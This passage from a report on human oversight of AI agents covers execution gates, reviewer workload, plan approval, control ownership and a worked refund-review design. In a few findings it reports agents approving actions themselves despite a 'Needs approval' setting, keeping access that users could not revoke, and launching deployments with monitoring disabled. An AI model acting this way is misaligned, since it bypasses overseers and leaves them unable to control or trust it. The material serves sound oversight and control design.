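The facts on the screen came from a monitor that recorded the agent's actions and tracked which files it had used to make others. In a separate test without reviewers, Hossain and colleagues used this monitor as an execution gate, which blocked an action if it broke the user's restriction or if the records were too incomplete to tell. They ran two agents based on small open models through 120 attacks each. The gate cut the share of runs with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. With the gate, each agent also completed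 four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

The 5.0% and 24.2% are not comparable because many of the attacks never led the agent to propose anything unsafe. The first agent made unsafe proposals in 58 of its 120 runs, and six of those, about one in ten, took effect despite the gate. That is still a good result for a control that needs no human attention.

The gate needs complete records, though. When the researchers removed some, the agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks, because the gate blocked whatever it couldn't assess. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person with a note of what is missing. They did not test this, but it fits the procedure above, since a person can often find the missing fact.

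### Measures that help reviewers

A better screen is one of many proposals for making review work. The evidence for most of the others comes from tasks without AI agents:

| Measure | Source of the evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and consequences on the screen | AI agents | Fewer unsafe approvals |
| Fewer prompts | AI agents | No better blocking in Yan's experiment |
| Approving plans | Usage records for AI agents | More rejections; effect on catches unknown |
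| Feedback on missed errors | AI agents and laboratory tasks | Programmers caught more defects in a second round, though practice may have helped |
| Planted cases | Visual search | More real targets found |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | AI advice | Less over-reliance |
| Breaks | Clock watching | Detection recovered after half an hour's rest |
| Rotation between tasks | Work on automation | Recommended, but carried over without a test on agents |
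| Practice without AI | Work on automation | Recommended, but carried over without a test on agents |

Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough, since Yan's participants became more permissive when they saw fewer. But it is still necessary if attention runs down with use, as Turan assumes. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When requests exceed the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Without a limit, reviewers will probably handle the extra requests by reading less.

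Approving a whole plan is a larger and more interesting decision than approving a single request, and in Anthropic's figures, users object to plans far more often. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command.

An approved plan should therefore limit later actions. If a user approves a plan to delete the test database, a permission checker can check each later deletion against that plan. Checkers improved greatly when they received a stated scope, but the scopes in that experiment were complete and correct. A plan that a user only skimmed before approving may be incomplete or wrong.

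Reviewers also need more choices than yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that can return control to a person, who may change the details of an action before it runs. OpenAI's Operator had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise actively on sensitive sites such as email. People can do well at correcting a detail such as a wrong amount, but they find it hard to sustain the attention that watch mode demands. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers must be able to pause the work, withdraw the agent's access and roll back what it has done.

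To find out whether any of this helps, a company has to measure how many bad cases its reviewers catch. One way is to plant bad cases. Reid and colleagues also suggest having someone take plenty of time to work out the right answers to past cases, then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The difference shows how much the workload reduces what reviewers catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends including matched cases with no flaw, which would reveal a reviewer who scores well by refusing everything.

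Response times are a poor measure of how carefully people review. *Habituation at the Gate* found that the time between a code submission and its approval rose, while reviewers commented less. Most likely, submissions waited longer in the queue and reviewers then spent less time on them. Even a record of active reading time would become unreliable once reviewers knew that managers were using it to judge them, since anyone can leave a page open.

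### Supporting overseers or replacing them

Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case for improving the conditions of review. They argue that someone has to assess an agent's actions as they happen because nobody can foresee all of its failures. Developers leave this job to users, who are trying to get their own work done at the same time. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should give overseers' needs the same priority as the agent's capabilities.

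They recommend adding friction at important moments, for instance by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. They also recommend breaks, practice without AI, and shifts that let several people share oversight of a long task. Nobody should review an action if they benefit from its approval, and managers should not reward reviewers for speed.

Many of these measures work even when the reviewer is tired, because someone else schedules the break or plants the error. They have an advantage over training reviewers to notice their own fatigue, because that training relies on the judgement that fatigue weakens.

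Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people might adapt to agents, as they learned to use search engines sensibly. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. This seems right, but the code-review experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that people can adapt if they find out what they missed, and users of agents often don't find out.

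Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, but reply that a tired person won't read an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found some support for this reply, since their clearer display mostly made people faster and more confident. Mitchell and colleagues also tell those who expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that companies need oversight now.

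Their proposals have drawbacks, some of which they acknowledge. Measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to discipline staff. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them think harder before accepting an answer. Breaks and practice take paid time. The paper draws its proposals from earlier research and does not test them on people who oversee agents.

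The case for replacing reviewers is strongest when the danger is visible in the command. In Anthropic's experiment, even fresh testers caught far less than the checker, so breaks alone would not close the gap. Better screens and feedback might narrow it, but closing it would require a much higher catch rate.

When judging an action requires something only the user knows, such as whose job a command would cancel, supporting human reviewers is more useful than adding enforced controls. This works only if the screen shows reviewers enough to apply what they know.

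The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also want limits on what agents may do and automated checks of whatever needs no judgement. We still lack an experiment that compares well-supported reviewers with a good checker on the same actions. Without one, it makes sense to automate checks for recognisable dangers first and use the time saved to review the remaining decisions.

Practice without AI is worthwhile under either approach. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people must still decide what a system is supposed to do, answer for its results and be able to stop it from outside. None of this requires them to approve individual actions, but they must understand the work to write sensible limits for it, and practice helps them keep that understanding.

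### Keeping the controls in order

Every enforced control needs a named owner with the authority to change it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends choosing an owner from outside the team that builds or runs the agents. That team receives all the complaints about wrongly blocked actions but may never learn about a harmful action that got through, so it has an incentive to loosen the rules.

The owner also has to know which rule applied to which decision. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The original approval was valid, but the payment now needs a senior reviewer. The system in the paper stores the facts and policy version behind each approval, and the approval lapses if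 any of them changes. The software checks that the approval still stands immediately before payment.

In a scripted replay of 42 cases, this system identified 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. It held back 14 of the approved actions and compensated for the one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck approvals, so the replay illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that it works better than other good designs.

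Tests of a control need harmless cases as well as harmful ones. At Gusto, about 10% of session records included a refusal by the checker, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the checker is working. But the number of refusals, like the number of approvals, doesn't show how many were right. A company should keep a set of harmful actions with harmless counterparts and run the checker on both whenever the model, its supplier or the rules change.

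Staff must be able to bypass a control in an emergency, and each bypass should leave a record. Bhadane and colleagues log such "break-glass" access. A control's owner can also use these records to find rules that probably need to change because staff keep overriding them for good reasons.

Settings may not do what their names suggest. Michael and Roesner tried commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. In Claude Cowork, an older session kept its access to a folder, and they found no way to revoke it within the app. Only six of the 21 research systems they surveyed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Administrators should therefore test each setting with a harmless action, then try to revoke the permission.

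People affected by a block need a way to appeal. The rule's owner should see the results, because a high rate of successful appeals, as in Michigan, is a sign that the rule itself is bad.

People can also become complacent about the control itself. A checker that reports no problems may be working well or switched off. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. It proposes planting flaws throughout an agent's activity and measuring the share that neither the monitors nor the staff find. This tests the monitors and staff together, including on cases the monitors never send to a person.

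### A worked example: customer refunds

Suppose an online shop uses AI agents to handle 2,000 refund requests a day. All volumes, rates and thresholds in this example are invented, and a real company would have to measure its own.

The shop starts with limits that software can check exactly. No refund may exceed what the customer paid, go to a different payment method or cover an item already refunded. Automatic refunds may not total more than $100,000 a day, which is about a third above the normal daily total. The payment software enforces these limits as money leaves the company, so they also cover errors that arise late in the process, like those at Knight Capital.

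Within those limits, refunds take one of three routes:

| Route | Requests a day | Which refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, with later audit | 1,500 | Up to $100, and the warehouse has scanned the returned item |
| Permission checker, with later audit | 380 | Other refunds up to $500, such as those that depend on a customer's photo |
| Person | 120 | Over $500, conflicting records, proposed refusals, or cases the checker can't settle |

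Automatic payments go out the next morning, so staff can cancel them until then. Customers wait a little longer, but a mistake caught the same day costs almost nothing. Agents can only propose refusing a refund, because the customer may have an explanation that fits none of the shop's categories.

A careful review takes four minutes, so reviewing every request would take 133 hours a day. Under this design, people review the 120 requests above, 40 audits, 10 appeals and 10 planted cases, which takes 12 hours a day. The shop has five reviewers and limits each to three hours of review a day, which leaves a fifth of their review time free for busy days. They work in half-hour sessions with other customer work in between, a pattern taken from Mackworth's experiments. One morning every two weeks, they settle refunds without the agent.

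The review screen shows the relevant refund rule and the consequence of approval, such as "This would be the customer's fourth refund for a missing parcel since June." These facts come from the order and payment records, not from the agent's summary. Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. If the warehouse reports after approval that only half the items came back, the approval lapses and the system holds the payment.

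Of the 10 planted cases each day, five should be refused and five are sound. The payment software holds all 10 so no money moves, and reviewers learn the right answer as soon as they decide. After 20 working days, the shop has results for 100 bad cases. If reviewers caught 70 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. The shop reports the catch rate for the whole team, which makes it less useful for disciplining individuals. If the reported rate falls below 60%, the owner of the controls looks for a cause in the screen, the workload or the rules.

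Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, develops a method for deciding whether audits of payments that no person reviewed justify automatic approval. A company sets separate limits for wrong approvals and wrong blocks, audits a random sample and automates only the decisions that the evidence supports. The audits also count towards the reviewers' workload. When Deng tried this on three sets of past transactions with simulated audits, the method automated between 67% and 84% of decisions. Automation was delayed when there were too few audits, but doing too many took up the reviewer time that automation was supposed to save.

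The shop wants fewer than 1% of automatic refunds to be wrong. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n random audits would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The shop audits 15 refunds a day from each automatic route, so it needs 20 working days without an error before it can be reasonably confident that a route meets the target. A single error raises the requirement to 473 audits, or 32 working days.

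Old audits are weaker evidence, because fraudsters change their methods. Deng proves that past results can't guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast that rate can change. If the shop assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, and its audits are 30 days old on average, the audits have to show a rate below 0.7%. That takes 427 audits without an error. Auditors also miss some wrong refunds. If they notice only 60% of them, an observed rate below 1% means a true rate below about 1.7%.

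The other ten daily audits re-examine refusals, because many customers with a good case will never appeal. A reviewer who did not make the original decision handles these audits and the appeals.

The head of payments risk owns the limits. The customer service manager, who has targets for speed, can't change them. In an emergency, a shift manager can raise the daily cap for one hour with a written reason, and the head of payments risk reads every record of this the next day. Each morning, before the agents start work, the software attempts a test refund to the wrong card. If the payment system accepts it, the agents stay off. Once a month, the shop sends 50 disguised bad requests through the whole process and counts how many would have been paid.

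If audits show that too many refunds of up to $100 are wrong, the owner can lower that limit to $50. More requests will then go to the checker, which will send some of them to human reviewers. The reviewers have time for about 45 more cases a day. If they get more than that, the shop has to let customers wait or hire another reviewer.
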